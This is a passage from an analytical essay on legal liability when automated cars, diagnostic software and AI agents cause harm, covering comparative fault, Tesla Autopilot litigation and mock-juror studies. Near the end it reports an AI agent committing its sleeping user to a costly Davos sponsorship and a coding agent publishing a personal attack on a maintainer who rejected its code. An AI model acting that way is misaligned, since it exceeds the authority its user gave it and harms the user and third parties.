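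The inference helps most when the car has done something plainly wrong. A taxi driving into a pole on a dry, empty street is similar to the falling barrel. When a taxi is struck from behind, the circumstances weigh against the claimant, because such crashes ordinarily happen when the driver behind is careless.

Casey's method adds to the difficulty because investigators look first for a negligent person and infer that the software was at fault only if they find none. In the plastic bag case, they would find a driver following too closely and stop there. But under comparative fault both sides can be to blame, and the Florida and New York cases on sudden stops allow a jury to consider both. Casey's method works for crashes with one careless party, but a jury dividing fault would also have to examine the braking.

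The doctrine's strength also varies by state. In most states a jury may draw the inference but does not have to, while in a few the defendant must rebut it. South Carolina does not recognise the doctrine. When nobody can explain a crash, Casey's proposal also gives the company a reason to produce its records, because a jury can make the company pay if it cannot clear itself.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes a similar view of AI in general. He argues that established tort principles can deal with the harm it causes, and that early laws aimed at one technology tend to entrench the companies already in the market. The claim is plausible for legal doctrine, and no case involving a driverless car has yet shown that negligence law is inadequate. It is less persuasive about cost, because people who cannot afford to bring a claim gain little from a sound rule.

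### What a small claim can pay for

Smith collected a decade of US verdicts from a legal database. In about 82,000 motor-vehicle negligence cases, defendants won 35% of the time, and the median award when the claimant won was $30,000. In about 4,700 vehicle product cases, defendants won 53% of the time, and the median award was $2 million. Much of the gap in awards probably reflects more severe injuries in the product cases, since the median awards for deaths were closer, at $2 million for negligence and $5 million for product claims. Smith's explanation is that product claims are expensive to prove, so claimants and their lawyers tend not to pursue them fully unless the injuries are severe.

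A rough calculation shows how severe an injury must be to justify the cost of suing. Suppose the experts cost $100,000, the company's share of the fault is 40%, and the claimant wins 47% of the time, as in Smith's product cases. The driver's loss must then be about $530,000 for the expected award to cover the experts, before the lawyer is paid. The average bodily-injury payment in the Insurance Research Council's data was a little over $20,000. At 40% fault, a claim of that size is worth about $8,000 against the company in a state with pure comparative negligence, and nothing in a state where the driver's share of the fault bars recovery.

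A driver who suspects that the taxi stopped for nothing has a legal argument but cannot afford to prove it, so the adjuster's rule of thumb usually decides the claim. Soh points out that these rules of thumb rest on earlier findings of fault, and that courts must decide how fault applies to automated cars before the industry can develop new ones. Insurers are better placed than drivers to bring the first cases. An insurer that has paid for two hundred collisions with the same fleet could spread one expert's fee over all of them, if it thought the rule of thumb was costing it enough.

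### Who holds the evidence

Casey expects companies to keep their cars' recordings carefully, because most recordings will show that someone else was to blame. Texas now requires commercial operators' vehicles to carry a device from which people can retrieve information after a collision. The requirement is part of an authorization scheme that became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

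Recordings help the driver behind only if the driver can get them, which usually requires a lawsuit unless the company cooperates. Someone must then pay to have the data interpreted, and it may still be inconclusive. Smith cites a New Jersey case in which a carmaker successfully argued that its own event recorder was unreliable. Companies also choose what to release first. In Herzberg's case, the poor-quality video misled the police chief before investigators had studied the data from the other sensors.

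The public record contains less evidence. The federal crash reports include a written account of each incident, but the operator writes it. Jang tested how well a language model could tell from these accounts whether the automated car was the striking or the struck vehicle, instructing it to go by the points of contact and ignore blame. Separate fields in the same reports record where each vehicle was damaged, and they show the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The model recognised only 7 of them, and the striking share of crashes was 4.1% in its answers, compared with 10.7% in the coded fields.

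Jang blames the operators' framing, which is plausible but hard to separate from other causes, such as accounts too brief to reconstruct the collision. The sample is small, and an experienced adjuster might do better. Still, software used to triage claims from these accounts would tend to clear the automated car of fault too often. This weakness does not affect Jang's finding that automated cars rarely strike others from behind, because it uses the coded fields.

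The accounts also leave things out. Jang found that the written account did not mention the police in at least 237 of the 512 crashes where a coded field named a police agency. At least 20 of the 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the airbag. A claimant who has only the account could underestimate how serious the crash was.

Other gaps make patterns across crashes harder to find. Tesla redacts its accounts, so someone who suspects that its cars often brake for no reason cannot search the federal files for similar incidents. Many minor crashes have also been missing from the files since the reporting threshold rose in June 2025, and unneeded braking would show up first in low-speed rear-end crashes. A pattern of similar crashes is one of the few kinds of evidence that a claimant could gather cheaply. European law will ease this problem by letting courts presume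 a defect in some cases.

Without records, even researchers use the same shortcut as insurance adjusters to decide fault. In their review of Waymo's early figures, Chen and Shladover assume that the other driver was at fault in the 55% of crashes in which Waymo's car was stationary. That assumption is usually right, but it is wrong for a car that has stopped on a freeway.

### A bigger slice of a smaller total

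Smith predicted that the companies behind automated driving would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. Like Marchant and Lindor, he reasoned that companies would be responsible for their software's mistakes, but he thought their share of the costs might even exceed the software's contribution to crashes. In one of his examples, a careless driver runs a stop sign and hits an automated car. A jury that would never blame a human driver in the automated car's place might expect software to anticipate the danger, and the maker might pay some or all of the damages if the careless driver had little insurance.

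In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, about a third of the human rate of 4.06. But Waymo seems to be liable in about a fifth of its crashes, judging by insurance claims, while only about 6% of the vehicle verdicts that Smith examined involved a product claim. Smith thought that 6% was comparable to the proportion of crashes that a vehicle failure helps to cause. These percentages measure different things, but they allow a rough answer to a question he left open, which is whether being liable for a large share of a few crashes costs a company more than being liable for a small share of many. Six per cent of the human rate is 0.24 crashes per million miles, and a fifth of Waymo's rate is 0.26, which is about the same.

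The two results are almost equal, but the figure for ordinary carmakers is too high, because bad maintenance causes many vehicle failures and makers win more than half of the verdicts. Waymo therefore probably pays for more crashes per mile than an ordinary carmaker, but for far fewer than human drivers and their insurers, who pay for roughly two per million miles.

Smith's suggestion that companies would pay for more than their software's real contribution has not come true so far. The one-fifth share implied by claims is close to the share of crashes that Teoh and colleagues' reviewers attributed to Waymo. No verdict like the one in Smith's stop-sign example has come to light against a driverless fleet, though one may still come because serious injury cases take years. Juries have already reached verdicts over driver assistance, where a human was meant to be supervising.

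Smith's cost estimates assumed that every vehicle was automated, which he called "pure fantasy", and that the industry would pay 54% of all crash costs. In mixed traffic the industry's share is much smaller, because most of the vehicles that hit a driverless taxi have a human driver, whose insurer pays. If the vehicle behind were automated too, the same presumption would only move the cost from one company to another. Casey expects the companies to settle these claims among themselves, as car insurers already do.

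## When a person is supposed to supervise the machine

When a private car using driver assistance brakes for a plastic bag and causes a crash, the claim ordinarily goes to the driver's insurer, not the company that wrote the software, even if the driver's only mistake was failing to override it. An eight-car pile-up on San Francisco's Bay Bridge on Thanksgiving Day 2022 may have been such a crash. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes a Tesla moving suddenly into the far left lane and stopping, leaving the cars behind unable to stop in time. The crash injured nine people, including a two-year-old. The Tesla's driver said its "Full Self-Driving" software, which needs constant supervision despite its name, had braked without cause.

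An adjuster would start by presuming that the drivers behind were at fault, and would put any fault for the stop on the Tesla's driver. Human drivers and their insurers would then pay for the whole pile-up, unless somebody was hurt badly enough to justify a product claim. By then, Tesla owners had sent NHTSA 354 complaints about unneeded braking in nine months, and the regulator thought the problem might affect up to 416,000 vehicles.

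### Why supervisors miss errors

Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to catch about one mistake a year and spends the rest of the time watching a system that does not need their help. People are bad at this kind of watching, and a more reliable system can make them worse at it. When a mistake happens, they may have a second or two to notice it, understand it and take over.

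Robertson draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", in which adding automation changes how people behave and makes the whole system less safe. In one of Robertson's examples, German police followed a Tesla along the Autobahn for fifteen minutes, sounding horns and sirens, while it held 110 kilometres per hour. The driver had reclined the seat and appeared to be asleep.

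NHTSA reached a similar conclusion when it investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and degree of control over the car encouraged them to trust it. Crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all occurred with every version of Tesla's hardware. Because the regulator started from crashes, it could not determine how many of these drivers would have been just as inattentive in an ordinary car.

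In a negligence case, the difficulty of watching a machine that rarely fails is not much of an excuse, because a reasonable driver would have been watching the road. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term fits a driver who had one second to react much better than one who had ten.

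### Is the driver always responsible?

Tesla, like many other carmakers, maintains that the driver is fully responsible whenever they could have taken over. This rule has some appeal because it is simple, the driver chose to switch the system on, and the car told them to stay ready. It also fits SAE's guidance for Level 2 systems.

Robertson thinks the carmakers are probably wrong about the current law and wrong about what the law should be. A driver's carelessness does not automatically excuse the maker of a defective product, and comparative fault lets a jury divide the loss between driver and maker. If a driver trusted the system because of the maker's marketing and could not retake control in time, she expects the maker to face primary liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's fault. On policy, she argues that the person and the software drive together, so courts should judge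 them as one system and put liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Who can most easily prevent a crash depends on whether you look at one trip or the whole fleet. On one trip, the driver can prevent it just by looking up. Across a fleet, some drivers will always fail to look up, despite the manual's instructions, and a single software change might catch many of their lapses. Tesla (2025) argued in a court motion that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others, and that making the company pay for the reckless few would discourage it from adding such features. This worry is reasonable for features that cannot be improved cheaply, but less persuasive when the problem is a missing warning.

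### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a death between a supervising driver and the maker of his car. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot after dark on 25 April 2019 on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

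The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. Neither victim was at fault, so the dispute was entirely about how much Tesla should pay for a crash that its customer had also caused.

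The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. He also knew that Autopilot would not stop for stop signs and that watching for them was his job, although he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and never braked. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. A car at that speed needs roughly 300 feet to stop, including the driver's reaction time. Tesla's manual said the collision-warning system could monitor up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at that distance could have given McGee time to stop. Tesla replied that no car made in 2019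 would have prevented this crash, with McGee pressing the accelerator and the Tahoe parked off the road.

The claimants also criticized the design because the manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. They also argued that Tesla's monitoring of his attention had failed. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. This record hurt both sides, because it showed that McGee habitually ignored warnings and that Tesla had data showing the warnings did not work on him.

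Causation was the hardest part of the claim, because it is easier to show that automation makes people in general less attentive than to prove that it did so to a particular driver. The claimants' experts accepted that people also drop phones in ordinary cars and that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, believed McGee had relied on the car to make up for his lapse, but she conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

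Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims before trial but let the jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The verdict supports Robertson's view that makers share liability, but not her expectation that they would often bear the larger share.

### How 33% became $243 million

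The jury valued the harm at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owes only its 33% share, about $42.6 million. Under full joint and several liability, the claimants could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The fault percentages did not reduce this award, so it makes up 82% of what Tesla owes. Some reports, such as Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), give the verdict as $329 million because they add the punitive award to the full $129 million in compensatory damages.

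Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Its share of the compensation was less than that, so the refusal was a mistake only because of the punitive damages.

After the trial, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. The table shows what Tesla would owe in each case, in millions of dollars (rounded).

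| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages, and the harm revalued at $69 million | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

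The second row depends on how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which Tesla puts at three times the compensation. Tesla triples only its own share of the compensation. Tripling the full $129 million would give a cap of $387 million, far above the punitive award. So the 67% of fault that the jury assigned to McGee could reduce the punitive damages Tesla owes as well as the compensation.

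Insurance Journal reported that Judge Bloom rejected all of Tesla's requests in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling has come to light since. Florida's attorney general has also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

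The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla argues that Florida allows punitive damages only for reckless disregard for human life, and that a state appeal court refused them in 2025 on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also stresses that the jury blamed the driver for most of the crash. This point is weaker, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else is mostly at fault.

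### When the supervisor is the victim

When the supervising driver or the driver's family sues, the driver's fault counts against the claim. With the same 67/33 split, an injured driver could recover 33% of the loss in California and nothing in Florida under its 2023 law. The Florida rule therefore protects makers much more from claims by the people who use their systems than from claims by the people those users hit.

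Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has mostly avoided juries, settling at least four more Autopilot cases by February 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California.

Another settlement followed in September 2026. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes how Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck attending an earlier accident on a California freeway. He was traveling at 70 miles per hour, and the car's data showed that Autopilot had been engaged roughly 12 minutes before the crash. His family alleged that Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself, while Tesla said he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the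 car. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial. The settlement's terms are confidential, so nobody outside the case knows how much the driver's own fault reduced the payment.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

A driver's claim that the software was in control may turn out to be wrong. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. Less than a week later, her daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver for more than $1 million plus punitive damages. The driver had told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged, and the suit repeated this claim (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

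The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings in July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 miles per hour where the limit was 30. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but by less than 20%, and his car kept steering itself. Full acceleration is much closer to ordinary driving, so the family's claim against Tesla now looks weaker than the claim in Benavides, though it may still survive. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and the pedal data alone do not show whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately. If he was unconscious, his negligence would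 be harder to prove, and the family could argue that a well-designed car should block full acceleration towards a house. They would still need to show that such a design was feasible.

### Suing before anyone is hurt

Robertson also proposes that customers bring fraud and warranty claims when makers overstate what their systems can do, so that makers would pay for the overstatement before it caused an injury. But few buyers will sue alone over the price of an optional feature, so the proposal depends on class actions. In October 2026, the federal Ninth Circuit decertified a class of buyers who said Tesla had deceived them about self-driving. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

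Regulation has changed Tesla's marketing more than these suits have. After a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law, the company dropped the name to avoid a 30-day suspension of sales in the state, according to Electrek.

### A statute for shared driving

The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman want legislators to decide when a supervising driver is negligent. Their essay, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, proposes a state statute with four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Transition rules would specify when the computer driver has primary responsibility for avoiding harm and when the human does. The statute would also set clear conditions for finding the human negligent, so that a maker could not escape liability just by pointing to the complicated relationship between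 person and machine. They worry that a claimant could otherwise lose even though the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a human. They expect that courts deciding case by case would take a long time and reach inconsistent results.

The statute would matter most in crashes like the one on the Bay Bridge, if the software did brake without cause. The person at the wheel would have had very little time to respond, and a clear transition rule could keep the fault with the maker. It would probably matter much less in Benavides, because McGee had about 11 seconds to look up, or in Katy, if the driver deliberately floored the accelerator. Any fixed time limit for taking over would be somewhat arbitrary, since a driver can respond to a slow drift out of lane more easily than to a sudden swerve. But adjusters could apply one cheaply, which would help people whose claims are too small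 to pay for experts.

### Doctors who use diagnostic software

A doctor who reads scans with the help of software also supervises that software, and an injured patient will usually claim against the doctor or hospital first. Courts compare the doctor with a competent doctor in the same field, whether the doctor followed the software or overrode it.

An invented example shows why this position is difficult. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a cancer, and the software flags 9 of them along with 90 healthy scans. A doctor who dismisses a flag will be right about 91% of the time. But lawsuits will come from the other 9%, and in each one the patient's lawyer can show that the software found the cancer and the doctor overruled it.

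The 901 scans that the software didn't flag contain one more cancer. To find it, the doctor has to read all of them as carefully as they would without the software, which removes much of the reason for using it. A doctor who trusts the software on these scans will be right about 900 of the 901. If the patient whose cancer was missed sues, the software's maker can point to any instructions that leave the diagnosis to the doctor, as Tesla points to its manual.

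Doctors usually have minutes to act, rather than the seconds a driver has. But McGee could have checked the car's driving by looking up, while a doctor may have to redo the whole job to check the software. Insurers have no equivalent of the rear-driver presumption for deciding whether following or overriding the software was careless. Expert witnesses have to establish what a competent doctor would have done, and they may disagree while the software is new. The harm may also appear months later and can be hard to separate from the effects of the disease.

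Lawyers have already faced a simpler version of the problem. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed the lawyers because they did not check the decisions and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Elish's phrase does not fit these lawyers well, since they had plenty of time and could have looked the decisions up.

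### People who use software agents

Given a goal, software agents carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel or writing code. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

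A driver who falls asleep while using driver assistance is almost certainly negligent, but someone who sleeps while an AI agent works may be using it as intended. Any carelessness by that user must have happened earlier, for example in giving the agent access to money without a spending limit. The developer may also be careless if the agent can make a large commitment without asking for confirmation.

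A volunteer software maintainer reported that in February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The person running the agent had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not reviewed this one. The maintainer had never used the agent and, like Benavides Leon and Angulo, had no part in supervising the machine, so a court would only have to divide the blame between the person running it and whoever built it.

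Yao suggests borrowing from employment law, under which an employer is generally liable for what an employee does on the job but not for a private errand. A court would use the agent's log to find the point where it left the task its user had authorised. The user would be responsible for what the agent did before that point, and the developer might be liable for what it did afterwards. This works well when the instructions are clear, but less well in the Davos case because, as Yao acknowledges, permission to contact people widely can be read in more than one way. Unlike an employee on a private errand, an agent cannot be sued, so somebody else has to bear the loss.

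Under a recent California law, AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply because the system acted autonomously. The law does not specify how to divide fault between developers and users, so a user could have to pay for an error that only the developer could have prevented.

There is much less evidence here than for cars. Yao builds the argument on four cases, drawn from news reports, court documents and public incident reports, and nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. Insurers have no long-established rule of thumb for an agent that spends too much. The Davos loss was also too small to justify a lawsuit over the software's design, so the user paid, much like a driver who gets a stiff neck from running into a taxi that stopped for no reason.

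## How judges and juries divide blame between people and machines

The Davos loss was too small for anyone to work out percentages of fault. When a claim over software reaches a jury, the jurors have to choose those percentages, and some want to blame the software itself. The law does not let them, because software is not a legal person and has no money. The blame they would have given it must go to someone else, possibly the injured person.

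### Where the software's blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tracked blame over three rounds of questions. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and gave each juror two of four invented accidents involving generative AI: fraudsters clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, someone passes an AI-written diet plan to a friend with kidney trouble, a manuscript is leaked, and an AI system deletes a business's files. Each accident has a victim, a user who prompted the AI, and a company that deployed it.

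In the first round, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among those three and the AI system. Then the researchers told them that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide all of it among the three. In the last round, the researchers explained a legal rule and repeated the question, with an on-screen calculator that turned the percentages into dollars.

Among jurors who passed the attention checks, 36% blamed the AI system in at least one accident. They did so in nearly 40% of answers where the researchers had made the company a cause of the harm, and in 10% to 16% of answers elsewhere. Jurors who saw something like a mind in their everyday AI tools assigned the system only slightly more fault than the others did.

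Three jurors in the leaked-manuscript case each first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then dealt with the AI's 15% in three different ways.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Did blame move to the victim or user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | No |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Only on the strict measure |
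| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes, on both measures |

Under the strict measure, the company should take over all of the AI's share, so any noticeable part that reaches the victim or user counts as "leakage". Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The looser measure allows for jurors who, like Juror B, raise everyone's share in proportion to bring the total back to 100%. It counts only blame beyond these proportional increases, which appeared in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The victim's own share rose in 41% of answers under the strict measure and 14% under the looser one.

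The right measure depends on who should be liable for the AI's share of the fault. If a court treated the AI like an employee, the strict measure would be right, because an employer is liable for an employee's whole share. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two together. The looser measure resembles what many states do when one defendant cannot pay, which is to divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault.

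How a juror reassigns the software's share of blame can decide a claim, even if the juror's opinion of the driver stays the same. Suppose a juror in the plastic-bag crash privately blames the driver behind for 45%, the taxi company for 35% and the software for 20%. If the company takes on the software's share, the driver stays at 45% and recovers $55,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the juror scales up the other two shares in proportion, the driver gets 56% of the blame and recovers nothing under a 51% bar.

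Some of the shift in the experiment may reflect people changing their answers the second time, since no group repeated the question with the AI still on the list. In a real trial, the victim's lawyer would probably also tell the jury that the company is responsible for its own software, and nobody told these jurors that.

### Whether jurors work around a threshold

A juror who knows that one more point of fault will leave an injured person with nothing may be tempted to assign a lower percentage. In the last round, a third of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors learned only rules without a threshold. Each of the others learned one rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a 50% bar, joint and several liability, or a version of joint and several liability that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

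Jurors who learned about a threshold moved their answers across it in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of it. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

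The jurors who crossed the 50% line never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Others had given explanations in the first two rounds but gave none this time.

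Real juries appear to do this much more often. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) examined 823 state court jury findings from 2001 and 2005 that assigned the claimant a percentage of negligence. They compared states with pure comparative negligence to states with a 51% bar.

| Claimant's share of fault | Pure comparative negligence | 51% bar |
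|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% of findings | 52.0% of findings |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Some states bar claimants from recovering damages if their share of the fault is over a threshold. Juries in those states put the claimant over the threshold about a third as often as juries in states without a bar. After controls for the type of case, the parties and the state's population, the gap was 21.5 percentage points.

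People who are mostly to blame may not bother to sue in states where they would get nothing. Best and Donohue accept that this explains the shortage of very high percentages, but not the surplus between 40% and 50%, because claimants and their lawyers cannot predict a jury's figure that precisely. They are mostly right, but the missing claims do account for part of the surplus. If we take the pure states' findings and remove enough of those above 50% to bring them down to 7.6% of the total, the share between 40% and 50% rises from 28% to 33%, even if no juror changes a finding. In the states with a bar that share was 40%, so the missing claims leave about seven percentage points unexplained.

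The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors who learned about the 50% bar are the closest match to Best and Donohue's states. Only 27 of that group's 69 answers initially gave the victim between 50% and 70% of the blame, the range in which the researchers thought a juror might be tempted to lower the victim's share below the bar. Three of those 27, or 11%, dropped below 50%. Those jurors had also committed to a figure before they heard the rule, whereas a real jury usually hears it before deliberating and has a claimant in the room.

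### What juries know about the rule

Lawyers call a rule that hides the legal effect of fault percentages from the jury a "blindfold" rule, and one that reveals it a "sunshine" rule. Wisconsin courts created the blindfold rule in a line of rulings starting in 1890, on the theory that jurors should find facts and leave the consequences to the judge. Most of the first states to copy Wisconsin's 51% or 50% bar on recovery copied the blindfold too. The blindfold rule worked badly because jurors guessed at the law, sometimes wrongly. Where the bar was 50%, uninformed juries tended to split the blame evenly, unintentionally leaving the claimant with nothing.

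By 2012, most states required or allowed judges to tell juries how their findings of fault would affect the claimant's recovery. Of the 13 states in Best and Donohue's data that deny recovery to claimants more than 50% at fault (a 51% bar), only Wisconsin required judges to withhold this information. Wisconsin juries put the claimant above 50% in only one of 28 cases, so they may have known about the bar anyway. In 1995, Illinois again prohibited judges from telling juries, as part of a package meant to cut the cost of lawsuits, but its Supreme Court struck the package down two years later. Louisiana's new law requires the judge to explain the bar.

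Just before the Illinois ruling, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, tested whether hiding the 51% bar from juries saves defendants money. They filmed a four-hour mock trial based on a real Indiana crash, in which a 16-year-old pulled out in front of a pizza company's truck and suffered severe brain damage. Student juries watched the film and deliberated, 39 of them unaware of the bar and 45 aware of it.

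The informed juries put 44% of the fault on the defendants, and the uninformed juries put 34% on them. The difference came mainly from the pizza company's share, which rose from 16% to 29%, while the State of Indiana's share for the dangerous junction hardly changed. The girl won about four in ten trials before informed juries and about three in ten before uninformed ones, although that difference could be due to chance. The informed juries gave her less when she won, so her average recovery over all trials was about the same, at $1.03 million against $0.97 million. Under pure comparative negligence, she would have recovered an average of $1.41 million based on the uninformed juries' percentages.

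Best and Donohue found no sign that real juries reduce damages to make up for assigning the claimant a low share of the fault. Assuming every claim was worth $100, they calculated that the average claimant received $63.69 in states with a bar and $60.81 in the others. They suggest that the insurers who lobbied for the bar may be losing money because of it. This holds only for cases that reach a verdict, because the bar also lowers what adjusters offer and discourages some people from claiming, and jury findings show neither effect.

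Nguyen and colleagues argue that because crossings are rare, legislators could safely apply joint and several liability where several parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single injury. A victim could then collect the whole award from the company, even if jurors had shifted some of the AI's blame onto a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon, which have mostly abandoned the rule, still apply it to some kinds of pollution. The change would not help in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim. In the taxi crash, the rule would protect the passenger, but the driver behind would still lose whatever share of the damages the jury assigned to that driver.

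Their evidence that jurors would not abuse the rule is thin. Before they heard about joint and several liability, the jurors in that group gave the company no fault in 58 of 68 answers. Afterwards, two of those 58 answers changed to 10%. That is a small proportion, but it matters because even a slight share of fault can make a defendant pay almost everything. In 1987 Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Walt Disney World pay 86% of a loss when the jury had found it 1% at fault. Leibman and colleagues' juries, who had heard lawyers argue, also shifted fault to the company much more readily than online survey respondents did. The proposal may still be good, but a test of it should include a lawyer asking jurors to assign the company 1% of the fault.

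### How judges treat a driverless taxi

Judges decide some cases without a jury, and Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether they treat a human driver and a machine alike. At training conferences, 967 judges, nearly all of them sitting trial judges, read a short written case. Each time, a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had dazzled either the driver or the car's sensors. The same company owned the taxi in every version, and the judges read that its self-driving cars and human drivers had similar accident rates.

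In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. They came from Ohio, Texas and Minnesota, where a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing, and the case description included this rule. The difference in fault therefore also affected whether the pedestrian received anything. Two-thirds of the judges gave her some compensation when software was driving, compared with half when a person was.

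Some judges read about a named driver, who received an average of 39% of the fault when called "Brad", 43% when called "DeShawn" and 47% when called "Bonnie". Bonnie's share was not statistically distinguishable from the software's, so how much extra blame the software gets for being a machine depends on which human we compare it with.

Rachlinski and Wistrich give a good reason for the gap. A driver can cause a crash in a moment of inattention, while a software failure may reflect choices that engineers had months to test. Smith's proposed standard would also lead a judge to treat software more strictly than people.

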